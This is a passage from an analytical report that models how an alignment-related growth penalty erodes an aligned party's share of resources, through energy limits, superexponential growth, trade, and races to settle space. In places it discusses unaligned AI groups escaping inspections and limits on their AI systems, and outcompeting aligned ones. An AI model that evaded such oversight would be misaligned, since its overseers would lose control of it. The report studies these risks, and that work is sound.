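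Other limits on computing are also far away. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle run about 10^40 times faster than an ordinary one from around 2000. That is 133 doublings, although the computer would have to use its entire mass as energy. The Center also cites the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who considered how much a civilisation could compute while expanding into space at the speed of light. Krauss later said that Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every two years or so, could continue for less than 400 more years. At one doubling every two years, that is fewer than 200 doublings.

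An extra doubling of output reduces the aligned party's relative share only if the growth penalty applies to that doubling. If both parties can buy a better chip, both get more from each joule and the ratio between them does not change. The same is true of lamps, heat pumps and most published science. If each party develops its own technology in secret and the aligned party does so more slowly, the penalty applies in full. The 22 doublings of computing efficiency would then count, raising the total to the last energy limit from 111 to about 133.

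### Whether output can grow on a fixed energy supply

Much of the economy is not obviously physical. Counselling, art dealing and software can earn more money each year without using much more energy. Economists call this separation of output from physical resources *decoupling*. If decoupling could continue forever, a limit on energy would not limit output.

Murphy argues that the economy cannot keep growing indefinitely after physical growth stops. Suppose physical growth stops when half the economy is decoupled, and total output goes on growing tenfold a century. The physical part stays the same size, so it falls to 5% of the economy after one century and 0.5% after two. People would then spend only 0.5% of their income on all their food, energy and materials. Murphy finds this absurd, because one rich person could buy up the entire supply of these essentials and then raise the price.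 He expects the price of essentials to stop falling eventually, and the rest of the economy to stop growing when it does, probably within a century of the end of physical growth.

He illustrates this with an economy in which decoupled activities can never exceed 75% of output. Output can then rise from twice the size of the physical part to four times, which is one doubling. If the physical part could shrink to 1% of the economy, there would be 5.6 doublings, and at 0.1% there would be nine. Unless decoupling has no limit, the dispute is over a few doublings, compared with 13 to 111 from energy.

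Economists reply that there may be no limit, because output measures what people will pay for things, and they will pay more for a better medicine or film even if it took no more energy to make. Farming is a precedent. It once employed most workers and now employs very few in rich countries, though food is still essential. In his 2011 post, Murphy objected that farmers' wages would have to fall far below everyone else's if food became almost free. Wages did not fall that far in rich countries, because each farmer came to feed many more people.

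Output can keep doubling on a fixed quantity of energy, with energy holding a 5% share of the economy, if the price of energy rises as fast as output. At that price, nobody could buy all the energy cheaply. Murphy also didn't account for this in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, where he suggested that energy's share would settle at some minimum, say 5%, and that the other 95% could then no longer grow.

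The number of doublings left depends on how easily people can replace energy with other things, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. If it equals one, energy keeps a constant share and output can grow without limit on a fixed supply. If it is less than one, energy takes a rising share as everything else becomes abundant, and output approaches a ceiling. With an elasticity of one-half and an initial share of 5%, the ceiling is 20 times the starting level, or 4.3 doublings. Murphy's examples of cooking and shipping suggest that the elasticity will eventually be low, while the growth of software suggests a higher one. The question remains open because no data exist on an economy that has used a fixed amount of energy for centuries.

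Whether economic value can keep growing after energy use levels off may matter less for the division of resources between two parties than it does for economists. Anyone who cares about what happens to most of the matter and energy in the universe will mainly want to know who controls it, and growth stops changing that once energy use levels off. Further growth in the value of films and medicines would matter mainly if the richer party used its money to buy the other's energy.

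### Counting atoms

The highest limit in common use is based on the number of atoms available rather than the amount of power. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the economist Robin Hanson started from an economy that doubles every 15 years and noted that there are about 10^57 atoms in the Solar System and 10^70 in the galaxy. After about 3,000 years, or 200 doublings, every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy worth one person at today's standard of living. For every atom to support an economy as large as the whole world's today, output would have to grow by a factor of 10^70, which is 233 doublings.

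Hardly anyone thinks output could double 233 times. The argument deliberately sets a limit so high that growth must stop well before reaching it. All the starlight in the Milky Way allows 81 doublings of energy use, so 233 doublings of output would require each joule to produce about 5 × 10^45 times as much value as it does now. One objection is that dollars and atoms are different kinds of thing, and that no law of physics limits how much people can value one arrangement of atoms over another.

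Even over this maximum of 233 doublings, some penalties would not be ruinous. A 1% penalty would divide the ratio of the aligned party's share to everyone else's by five, so a party that started with 99% of resources would still have 95%. A 10% penalty would divide that ratio by ten million.

### The shares that remain at each limit

The table below applies the formula for relative share to the energy limits. Each cell is the aligned party's share of the total, and the first row uses the 6°C waste-heat threshold. The shares are this report's own calculations and do not come from Ord or Murphy.

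| Limit | Doublings | Start at 99%, 1% penalty | Start at 99%, 5% penalty | Start at 99%, 10% penalty | Start at 50%, 1% penalty | Start at 50%, 5% penalty | Start at 50%, 10% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat on Earth | 9.0 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.9% |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 13.3 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.7% | 38.7% | 28.5% |
| The Sun's output | 44.2 | 98.6% | 95.5% | 82.2% | 42.4% | 17.8% | 4.5% |
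| The Milky Way | 80.7 | 98.3% | 85.8% | 26.9% | 36.4% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Reachable galaxies | 110.6 | 97.9% | 68.2% | 4.4% | 31.7% | 2.1% | 0.05% |

The table counts the unaligned party's own doublings, but the energy limits apply to everyone's combined use. If we count the whole economy's doublings, an aligned party that starts with 99% of resources and has a 10% lower growth rate ends with about 97%, 77%, 19% and 3% at the four energy limits, rather than 98%, 82%, 27% and 4%.

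The last two rows also assume that a growth penalty works the same way between stars as it does on Earth. It may not, since space settlement does not proceed by steady doubling.

The bounded loss is small in two cases for an aligned party that starts with nearly all resources. With a penalty of about 1%, the party loses about one percentage point of its share, even if growth continues to the last reachable galaxy. If growth never leaves Earth, it loses less than two points even with a 10% penalty. If growth does continue to the last galaxy, most of the loss at 10% comes after the economy has outgrown the Sun's energy output.

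Measured in doublings, this leaves time to fix the problem. Suppose the penalty is 10% until energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth, then falls to 1%. The aligned party would finish with 95% of the energy in the reachable galaxies instead of 4%. But at one doubling a year, the 13 doublings before the penalty falls would take only 13 years.

The bound does little to protect a party that starts with half. With a 5% growth penalty, it loses more than ten percentage points by the time energy use equals the sunlight reaching Earth. With a 10% penalty, it has less than a twentieth of the total by the time the economy uses the Sun's whole output. A large penalty can also erase a dominant party's lead. The average answer in the survey of economists discussed earlier implied a 26% growth penalty for people who consume part of their income while a rival reinvests everything. If that penalty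 persisted, a party starting with 99% would fall to about 90% at the first of these energy limits and about 3% at the second.

Even a party left with 4% of the energy from the reachable galaxies would have nearly 10^32 times as much as the whole world uses today.

### The largest penalty an aligned party can afford

Reversing the formula gives the largest penalty that keeps the loss within a chosen limit. If the aligned party's relative share may fall from R(start) to R(end) over n doublings, then

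τ(max) = log2(R(start) ÷ R(end)) ÷ n

For example, a party that starts with 99% and wants to keep at least 90% can let its relative share fall from 99 to 9, a factor of 11. Since log2(11) is 3.46, it can accept a penalty of up to 3.46 ÷ 110.6, or 3.1%, if growth continues to the last limit.

| Starting share and share to keep | Sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's output | The Milky Way | Reachable galaxies |
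|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, keep 98% | 7.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 99%, keep 90% | 26% | 7.8% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 99%, keep 50% | 50% | 15% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 50%, keep 45% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 50%, keep 25% | 12% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Counting the whole economy's doublings lowers these figures, mostly at the first limit, where 26% becomes 21%. At the last limit, 3.1% becomes 3.0%.

A party that starts with 99% of resources can tolerate a permanent penalty of about 3% and still keep 90% of all reachable resources. A party that starts level with its rival can tolerate only about 0.25% if it is to lose no more than five percentage points. An alignment method that uses 1% of its owner's machines would be within the first party's limit but exceed the second's.

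## When the larger party grows faster

The halving rule assumes that both parties' growth depends on the same g(t), so a boom speeds up both alike, even if one is 99 times as large as the other. But if a party's growth rate depends on its own size, the larger party can gain relative share despite a growth penalty.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's article on outgrowing the world that larger economies may come to grow faster than smaller ones. Output has recently doubled about every 30 years in most countries, so an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change after AGI, because people could then spend output on AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output. Growth would become *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

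*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) traces a similar loop through most of history. More ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The loop broke from about 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they became richer. Output per person there has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI systems that do research could restore the loop.

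### The hyperbolic equation

Davidson illustrates the argument with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. In words, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so when output doubles, the growth rate doubles too.

If Y0 is 1 and k is 0.03, the economy starts out growing at 3% a year. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. After 33.3 years the denominator reaches zero and output would be infinite. The accelerating history described earlier, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, follows this kind of curve. Some limit would end such growth before that date, as Ord expects, though output could rise by many orders of magnitude first.

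Two countries on the same curve stay a fixed number of years apart. In Forethought's example, the leader's output is 50% larger, which at today's 3% growth puts it 14 years ahead. It is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, but 14 years is then seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much. (The equation itself gives a lead of 11 or 17 years, depending on which of the two countries is growing at 3%.)

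### Adding a growth penalty

Davidson's argument has no growth penalty in it, and the extension that follows is this report's own. Suppose the two parties grow in isolation, and the aligned party grows at 1 − τ times the rate that its size would otherwise give:

A(t) = A0/(1 − (1 − τ)kA0t)

U(t) = U0/(1 − kU0t)

The aligned party's output would become infinite after 1/((1 − τ)kA0) years, and the unaligned party's after 1/(kU0) years. The aligned party gets there first, and pulls ahead, if

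(1 − τ)A0 > U0

An aligned party that starts at 99 to 1 wins easily. The left side is 89.1 with a 10% penalty and 9.9 with a 90% penalty. Even with the 90% penalty, the rival would have grown by only 11% by the time the aligned party's output became infinite. Only a penalty of about 99% would cancel the head start.

Under the same equations, an aligned party that starts level with its rival falls much further behind than the halving rule predicts. With a 10% penalty, it is below 1% of the rival's size by the time the rival has doubled ten times, compared with 50% under the halving rule. With a 1% penalty, it is at 9%, compared with 93%. To break even, the aligned party must start with 1/(2 − τ) of the total, where τ is the penalty, or 52.6% at a 10% penalty. It eventually owns nearly everything if it starts just above that share and almost nothing if it starts just below.

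### How strongly growth depends on size

Davidson's equation makes the growth rate exactly proportional to output, which is a strong assumption. Ord discusses a more general law in which output rises each year by kY^r, so the growth rate is kY^(r−1). Davidson's equation is the case r = 2. At r = 1 the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the aligned party pulls ahead if its starting relative share exceeds (1 − τ)^(−1/(r−1)).

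| r | Starting share of the total needed, 10% penalty | Largest penalty that a party starting at 99% can overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | None |
| 1.02 | 99.5% | 9% |
| 1.1 | 74% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 90% |
| 2 | 53% | 99% |

An aligned party with 99% of resources can overcome a 10% penalty even if growth depends only weakly on size, as long as r is above about 1.023. A party with 60% needs r to be at least 1.26.

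Nobody knows the value of r for an automated economy. In the version of the law that Ord derives for AI software research, r equals 1 + λ − β. λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work, while β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. So r is below 2, and it is below 1 if β is larger than λ. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) added feedback between research in different industries, and from higher output to research budgets. In its simulation of full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth headed to infinity within six years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses the difficulty that λ represents, that research may not speed up much when more researchers work at once.

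The historical evidence is mixed. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses estimates of world population going back a million years. For most of that time, technology limited how many people could survive, so population is a rough measure of technology. Kremer's estimates imply an r of between 1.9 and 2.4, though he advises treating them with caution. But the economist Charles Jones has pointed out that growth rates in industrial countries have been roughly constant since the 1870s, while the number of researchers has risen enormously.

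Ord also describes growth that speeds up forever but never becomes infinite, for example when the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of output. Any growth penalty then eventually cancels any head start. The aligned party moves along the same curve as its rival, but slower by the fraction τ, so if it starts L years ahead, the rival catches up after L/τ years. With ordinary exponential growth, a 99 to 1 start is a lead of 6.6 doublings, and dividing by τ = 0.1 gives the 66 doublings to parity calculated earlier. On Davidson's curve, the aligned party can stay ahead because the curve ends at a fixed date, which it may reach before the rival catches up.

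The distinction may not matter in practice. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of output and, without a penalty, the aligned party would grow 5.6 times as fast as its rival. With a 10% penalty and a starting ratio of 99 to 1, the rival would need to double about 43 million times to catch up, but physical limits allow only a little over a hundred doublings of energy use.

### Copying factories and inventing better ones

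Binder's calculation of the fastest growth from existing technology does not depend on the size of the economy. If every industry doubles in the right proportions, the economy can double again at the same speed. A small isolated economy that could make everything it needed would therefore grow as fast as a large one. Size matters when growth comes from new technology, because inventing a blueprint takes the same effort whether one factory uses it or a thousand do.

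Producing more also teaches people and AI systems how to produce better. In the comments on Forethought's article, Davidson argued that if the rest of the world had more factories than a leading company when it caught up in AI, its next doubling would add more factories than the company had ever built. The rest of the world would learn more as a result, and its factories would then double faster as well. He added that the argument assumes learning depends mainly on the number of units produced, and that a company with much smarter AI might learn more from each unit.

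A size advantage based on new technology ends when there is little left to invent, but the lead it produces can take many more doublings to erode. Suppose an aligned party starts at 99 to 1, has a 10% penalty and grows in isolation on Davidson's curve until it has doubled five times. Its ratio to the rival rises from 99 to about 3,100. If the rival then received all the new technology at once, and both parties grew by copying factories, at rates that don't depend on size, the rival would have to double about 50 times to bring the ratio back to 99.

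### Regions that lost contact with each other

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between continents, creating the nearest thing to an experiment. The Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania then had almost no contact until about 1500. Kremer's population equation, which has the same form as Davidson's, predicts that regions with more land, and so more people initially, would advance faster.

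By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania was last, without boomerangs or fire-making. The Old World has 2.2 times as much land as the Americas, so if both began with the same population density, it started with 2.2 times as many people. By 1500 it had 29 times as many, about 407 million against 14 million. Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, had lost its whole population by then.

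These are only a few regions, and the equation fits them unevenly. When Kremer chose k to match the Old World's population in 1500, the equation gave the Americas less than a sixth of their actual population. One possible reason is that growth depends on size less strongly than the equation assumes. Kremer's other suggestions include errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality.

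### What trade does to the formula

Kremer notes that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer, because it can use technology from all over the world. As long as technology spreads, even slowly, a country's own population does not determine its rate of progress.

If the aligned and unaligned parties trade freely and can buy the same technology, each party's growth depends on the size of the whole economy. The unaligned party grows at k(A + U) and the aligned party at (1 − τ)k(A + U). The shared term k(A + U) replaces g(t) in the original derivation and cancels out in the same way, so the halving rule applies again, whatever the starting sizes.

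A large aligned party does worst when free trade is combined with superexponential growth, because it loses the advantage of its size while the economy doubles faster and faster. If the world economy starts at 3% growth and follows Davidson's curve, ten doublings take 33 years, compared with about 230 years at a steady 3%.

Most trade falls between free exchange and isolation. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, modelled this range with a number ω (omega) that runs from 0 for closed borders to 1 for free trade. In their model, a country's income per person is proportional to its own share of the world's population plus ω times everyone else's share.

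Across up to 113 countries between 1960 and 2000, the correlation between a country's population and its growth in income per person was 0.43 among relatively closed countries and 0.11 among open ones. In a relatively closed economy such as Argentina's, a population ten times larger was associated with 0.78 percentage points more growth a year. At South Korea's level of trade, it was associated with 0.33 points more, and among the most open countries with no additional growth. These effects are far smaller than they would be if the growth rate were proportional to size. In the model they are also temporary, because a larger market raises the income a country eventually reaches but not its long-run growth rate.

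The same reasoning applies to two parties whose growth depends on size. If each benefits fully from its own economy and gets a fraction ω of the benefit of the other's, the aligned party grows at (1 − τ)k(A + ωU) and its rival at k(U + ωA). A very small rival gets nearly all its growth from the aligned party's economy, so it grows at about ωkA, while the aligned party grows at about (1 − τ)kA. The rival therefore gains relative share only if ω is greater than 1 − τ.

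With a 10% penalty, an aligned party that starts with 99% of resources gains relative share unless its rival gets at least 90% of the benefit of the aligned party's economy. The aligned party can cancel the penalty by withholding, or charging for, slightly more than a tenth of that benefit. Monitors in Mohseni's model remove a growth penalty by confiscating resources, but here the majority only has to limit what it sells. A smaller majority has to withhold more. An aligned party needs 58% of resources to gain relative share if its rival gets 50% of the benefit (ω = 0.5), and 74% if its rival gets 80% (ω = 0.8).

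### Why a bloc needs more than half

Trade also changed Davidson's conclusion. With no trade anywhere, the biggest economy would eventually outgrow all the others. But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries trade with each other, they form a bloc with three-quarters of output and outgrow it. A country or bloc can then outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half.

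Forethought's article gives two ways to reach more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Alternatively, one country could gain share by leading in AI, much as Britain gained share during and before the industrial revolution, going from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900. An eightfold gain relative to everyone else would take the United States from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total. But Britain's gain took four centuries, and much of the world could not copy its machines quickly.

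A country with more than half of all resources also has a strong position in negotiations, because if talks fail it can stop trading and still outgrow the rest. A country with a quarter can't make that threat. Its share would shrink towards zero if it stopped trading, so the most likely deal leaves everyone's share unchanged.

On Davidson's curve, an aligned bloc with a 10% growth penalty needs 52.6% of resources, rather than half, to keep pace with an unaligned bloc that holds the other 47.4%. The aligned party also has to act as a single economy. If the 99 aligned groups in the first example did not trade with one another, each would fall behind the rival, even though together they began with 99% of resources.

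One objection Davidson considers is that no country makes everything it needs, and chips in particular require work by companies in many countries. He replies that if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually, accepting somewhat slower growth for a while. If output were doubling every year or faster, that slower period would soon be over.

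How much output an aligned bloc can lose depends on the size of its majority. On Davidson's curve, a bloc that starts at 99 to 1 with a 10% penalty could lose far more output than its rival and still pull ahead. A bloc that starts at 60 to 40 could lose only about a quarter of its output if the rival lost none.

Another objection is that success would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own citizens from splitting off. An aligned bloc has an extra reason to worry, because members who stopped spending resources on alignment would need less than half of the bloc's resources to outgrow the others.

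Davidson finds most convincing the objection that countries behind the leader can copy its technology, and he thinks the leader could prevent this only with a large, well-coordinated effort. He leaves military force out of the argument. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected that the US economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons prevent the US from dominating either country. Davidson replied that a country controlling almost all resources would still decide most of the long-run future, which is the kind of influence Christiano cares about too.

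### Whether cutting off an unaligned minority would work

By default, trade will probably be extensive. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the country that leads in AI, so AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. Forethought's article gives the example of American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots with German machines. An unaligned AI company inside the same market could buy the same chips and robots as anyone else. The halving rule is therefore the better starting assumption, and the aligned party would have to restrict trade to gain from its size.

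Whether restrictions would work depends on where the rival's growth comes from. If its factories can already make every part they need, including chips, cutting it off would hardly slow it, and the aligned party's relative share would keep falling. If it depends on the majority for new models, designs and chips, cutting it off could slow its growth sharply. At 99 to 1 on Davidson's curve, an isolated minority would grow at a hundredth of its former rate. At the same split with r = 1.1, it would grow at 63% of its former rate, slow enough for an aligned party with a 10% penalty to gain on it.

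Export controls on AI chips, which the United States and its allies already impose on some countries, could help show how much size and access matter to growth. Size and access matter a lot if industry in those countries falls further behind with each new generation of chips, and little if it keeps pace as automation spreads. Economists would also need to know how much growth came from better designs, since a country that grows mainly by building more of the same machines could keep pace for a while without access to new designs.

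Isolation could also help an unaligned minority. A group with better technology than the majority would keep its discoveries to itself, and a group beyond the majority's reach would escape inspections and any limits on what its AI systems may do.

A minority that controls something essential has even more leverage. Commenting on his own article, Davidson gave the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. If the first company to build AGI refused ASML's terms, ASML could wait six months and sell to a competitor. An aligned majority that needed an unaligned supplier in the same way would lose months of growth by cutting it off. The majority might prefer to pay the supplier a large share of the profits, which the supplier could then invest.

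## How shares are set when growth depends on settling space

A party can grow by building more equipment near the equipment it already has until it uses the Sun's whole output, which is about 44 doublings above today's energy use. To grow much further, it has to reach other stars, and no ship can travel faster than light.

A party that settles outward in every direction controls at most a sphere whose radius grows no faster than the party's ships travel. The sphere's volume therefore grows with the cube of the time since departure, so after twice as long it contains eight times as many stars. Because the cube root of 2 is 1.26, each doubling of the volume takes 26% of the time that has already passed. Settlers who left 1,000 years ago need another 260 years to double their volume, then about 330 for the next doubling and 410 for the one after.

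*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) explains that neither colonisation nor reproduction can stay exponential, because each new entity takes up space.

Counting doublings stops working here because slower ships do not lower the growth rate. If ships travel at speed v, the settled volume after t years is proportional to (vt)³, which grows at a proportional rate of 3/t whatever the value of v. A party with slower ships has a smaller sphere that grows by the same percentage each year as its rival's.

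Growth with the cube of time is an approximation. The Milky Way is a thin disc, so a settlement that has outgrown the disc's thickness grows with the square of time until it leaves the galaxy. Galaxies also come in clumps, and Ord notes that cosmologists treat matter as evenly spread only over distances above about 300 million light years, and that a ship would have to travel at about 2% of the speed of light to get that far.

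The growth penalty from earlier sections still has some effect, because settlers stop to build their next ships. Suppose each hop covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. The settlers then need 20 doublings of local industry before they can launch again. At one doubling a year, the unaligned party launches every 40 years. An aligned party with a 10% growth penalty takes 42.2 years, so its frontier advances about 5% more slowly and it settles 15% less volume. Between galaxies the effect is negligible, because the journey takes millions of years and the penalty adds only about two.

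### Ships that are 1% slower

If the aligned party's ships are 1% slower than its rival's, the share it loses depends on whether the parties divide space between them or race for it. The reasoning about both cases is this report's own.

If the parties agree to divide the sky equally, each settles only in its own directions. An aligned party whose ships are 1% slower gets 0.99³, or 97%, of the rival's volume. This ratio is the same after a thousand years as after a billion, because the loss does not compound. The aligned party's share of the total is 49.2% instead of 50%. If its ships were 10% slower, it would get 73% of the rival's volume, and if they were half as fast, it would get an eighth.

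This changes the bottom rows of the earlier table of shares, which applied the halving rule all the way to the last reachable galaxy. An aligned party that starts with 99% of resources and has a 10% growth penalty holds 82% when the economy reaches the Sun's output. If the parties then divide the sky in that proportion and the aligned party's ships are 10% slower, it ends with 77% of the settled volume, compared with 4% under the halving rule.

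The outcome is very different if both parties leave the Solar System together, head for the same places, and keep whatever they reach first. If the aligned party's ships are 1% slower, they arrive second everywhere, and the party could end up with almost nothing. At half the speed of light, they reach the nearest star about a month late. They reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, about 50,000 years late, by which time the rival could have spread 25,000 light years from its landing point. For a galaxy ten times as far away, the gap is 500,000 years, long enough for the rival to settle all of it.

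A large initial share of resources offers little protection in a race to settle space. *Space races* summarises a model in which a civilisation needs only a small fraction of one solar system's resources to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. A rival with 1% of the Solar System might have enough to do the same. An aligned party with 99 times its rival's resources could therefore lose the race, although on Earth the same head start would last for 66 doublings at a 10% penalty.

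Leaving early helps the slower party, but only nearby. With a head start of 1,000 years and a speed of about half that of light, it stays ahead for roughly 50,000 light years, or half the width of the Milky Way. The faster ships then overtake it, and nearly all the reachable galaxies lie beyond that point.

Starting from a different place doesn't help the slower party much either. If the parties set out at the same time from stars 10 light years apart, the slower one arrives first only inside a ball with a radius of about 500 light years, and the faster one takes everything outside it.

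### What speed and delay cost

The 97% figure assumes that each ship holds a steady speed, but the expansion of space slows a coasting ship. Ord suggests that a crew could counter this by breaking the journey into short trips and speeding up again at each stop, or could use the slowing to brake without fuel, which would reduce the distance the ship can travel by up to half.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) counted the galaxies that probes could reach at different launch speeds. The last column below is a separate calculation for probes that coast all the way. It uses the standard model of cosmic expansion and reproduces the ratios between their three counts to within 1%.

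| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Galaxies lost if the ship is 1% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 3% |
| 80% | 762 million | 5% |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 17% |

The number of galaxies that ships can reach rises faster than the cube of their speed. Going from 50% to 80% of light speed would multiply the volume by 4.1 if ships held their speed, but it multiplies the number of galaxies by 6.6, because expansion slows a fast ship proportionally less. A ship at 98% of light speed has about 30% less momentum than one at 99%, so expansion slows it much more.

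Speed may be the wrong thing to compare, though, because an aligned party's actual disadvantage would be a heavier ship or less energy. Suppose equipment for checking the AI makes its probes 10% heavier than the rival's, and each launch uses the same energy. If the rival's probes leave at half the speed of light, the heavier ones are about 4% slower and reach about 12.5% fewer galaxies. If the rival's leave at 99% of light speed, the heavier ones are only 0.2% slower and reach 4% fewer. So if the parties divide the sky, the extra weight matters less as launchers improve. If they race for the same galaxies, being 0.2% slower would still be enough to lose nearly all of them.

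Ord's figures show how little delay costs when nobody else is racing. Expansion carries about 3 of the 20 billion galaxies out of reach for each year that people wait, a loss of one part in 5 billion. (Armstrong and Sandberg's counts imply a total nearer 6 billion, probably because they leave out more of the small galaxies.)

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
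| 1 year | 0.00000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Nearly all: 55 galaxies remain |

These proportions hold for any steady speed above about 2% of light speed. They also assume that expansion keeps accelerating, as most cosmologists expect.

Paul Christiano thinks settling space sooner matters little, and the table supports this as long as everyone waits. Raising the aligned party's final holdings by 1% makes up for 50 million years of delay. Ships that sustain a 1% higher speed reach 3% more volume, which makes up for about 150 million years. On these numbers, people could spend centuries making AI safer or working out what they want and lose almost none of the space they could settle.

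A lone civilisation that waits 100 years before expanding loses only one part in 50 million of the resources it could reach, but a civilisation with a rival can lose far more. If both have equally fast ships and the rival leaves 100 years earlier, the rival arrives first everywhere. The aligned party therefore needs to gain an advantage from the delay. If it uses those 100 years to make its ships 1% faster than the rival's, it overtakes the rival after about 5,000 light years and wins almost everything beyond.

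### Claiming the Sun's energy

The parties may largely settle their shares before any ship leaves for another star. In Forethought's article on outgrowing the world, Davidson relies mainly on superexponential growth but also makes an argument about unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could in principle raise its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

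Davidson thinks claims on this energy could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output. Without new resources to claim, that country eventually runs out of things to invent, other countries copy what it has, and its lead shrinks. If instead the country claims 90% of the Solar System's resources while it still leads, the others will have only 10% of the energy even after they catch up in technology. The leading country might also be able to secure everything beyond the Solar System.

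By the same argument, an aligned party with a growth penalty has a reason to want an early division, because its share falls with each doubling. In the earlier table of shares, a party that starts with 99% and has a 10% penalty holds 97.5% when energy use equals the sunlight reaching Earth and 82% when energy use equals the Sun's output. Dividing the Sun's output at the first point would fix the party's share at 97.5%.

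But an early division is only a claim on sunlight that nobody is collecting yet. People would have to enforce it through about 31 more doublings, against a rival whose industry is growing faster than theirs.

This assumes that each party can claim resources in proportion to its output. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the Solar System's energy. Other countries might see that they were about to lose everything and insist on a share. The leader might avoid a confrontation by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or might benefit from moving first.

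Exponential growth in unclaimed space gives some reason to expect the lopsided outcome. Imagine two countries of equal size that each send a small self-copying factory into space, where it doubles every year until the two together use all the available sunlight. If one factory starts two years earlier, it will be four times as large and take 80% of the energy. With a five-year lead, it will be 32 times as large and take 97%. Once a country's first factory is running in space, the size of its economy on Earth hardly affects its share. A rule that fixed shares in advance would prevent this, and so would an armed rival willing to stop the launch.

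*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever owns a *Dyson swarm*, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, will control the future because no economy on Earth could compete with it. On this view, economic strength on Earth is useful mainly for reaching space first or for keeping others out. The energy figures support the comparison between the swarm and Earth's economy, but the conclusion also requires one owner to hold the whole swarm, and Davidson leaves open whether that would happen.

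### Burning resources for speed

If arriving first matters most, settlers have a reason to spend resources on speed instead of on anything they value. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonists spreading between "oases", the usable regions around stars. Colonists land, grow, and launch seeds towards oases further out. Nobody can enforce property rights over an oasis that no one has reached.

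Selection produces this result whatever most colonists want. Some colonists stay at each star for a long time and build a pleasant society, while others launch again as soon as they can. After many generations, only descendants of the second group are still near the frontier. The strategies that remain there are those with the highest sustainable average speed. Hanson uses this effect to predict which oases the leading colonists choose, how long they stay, how many seeds they launch and how fast those seeds fly.

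In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith treats the cosmic commons as a case where competition leaves every participant worse off than if they all went more slowly and wasted less. If they can make binding commitments, they can agree to do so, for example by dividing up space. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such commitments easier.

He thinks the harder problem is a party that does not want to go more slowly. He describes "locust-like" value systems that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, locusts might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would avoid this if it could, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. It would happily sign an agreement not to burn galaxies, but locusts would gain nothing from signing because they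 want to burn them.

Locusts directly challenge the strategy-stealing assumption, because an aligned party can copy their method only by destroying what it hoped to keep. In Carlsmith's example the method makes expansion just 1% faster, and how much that matters depends on how space is divided. If locusts have to stay in their own half of the sky, they get about 3% more volume than the aligned party, though they destroy what they get. If the two sides race for the same galaxies, locusts win almost everywhere.

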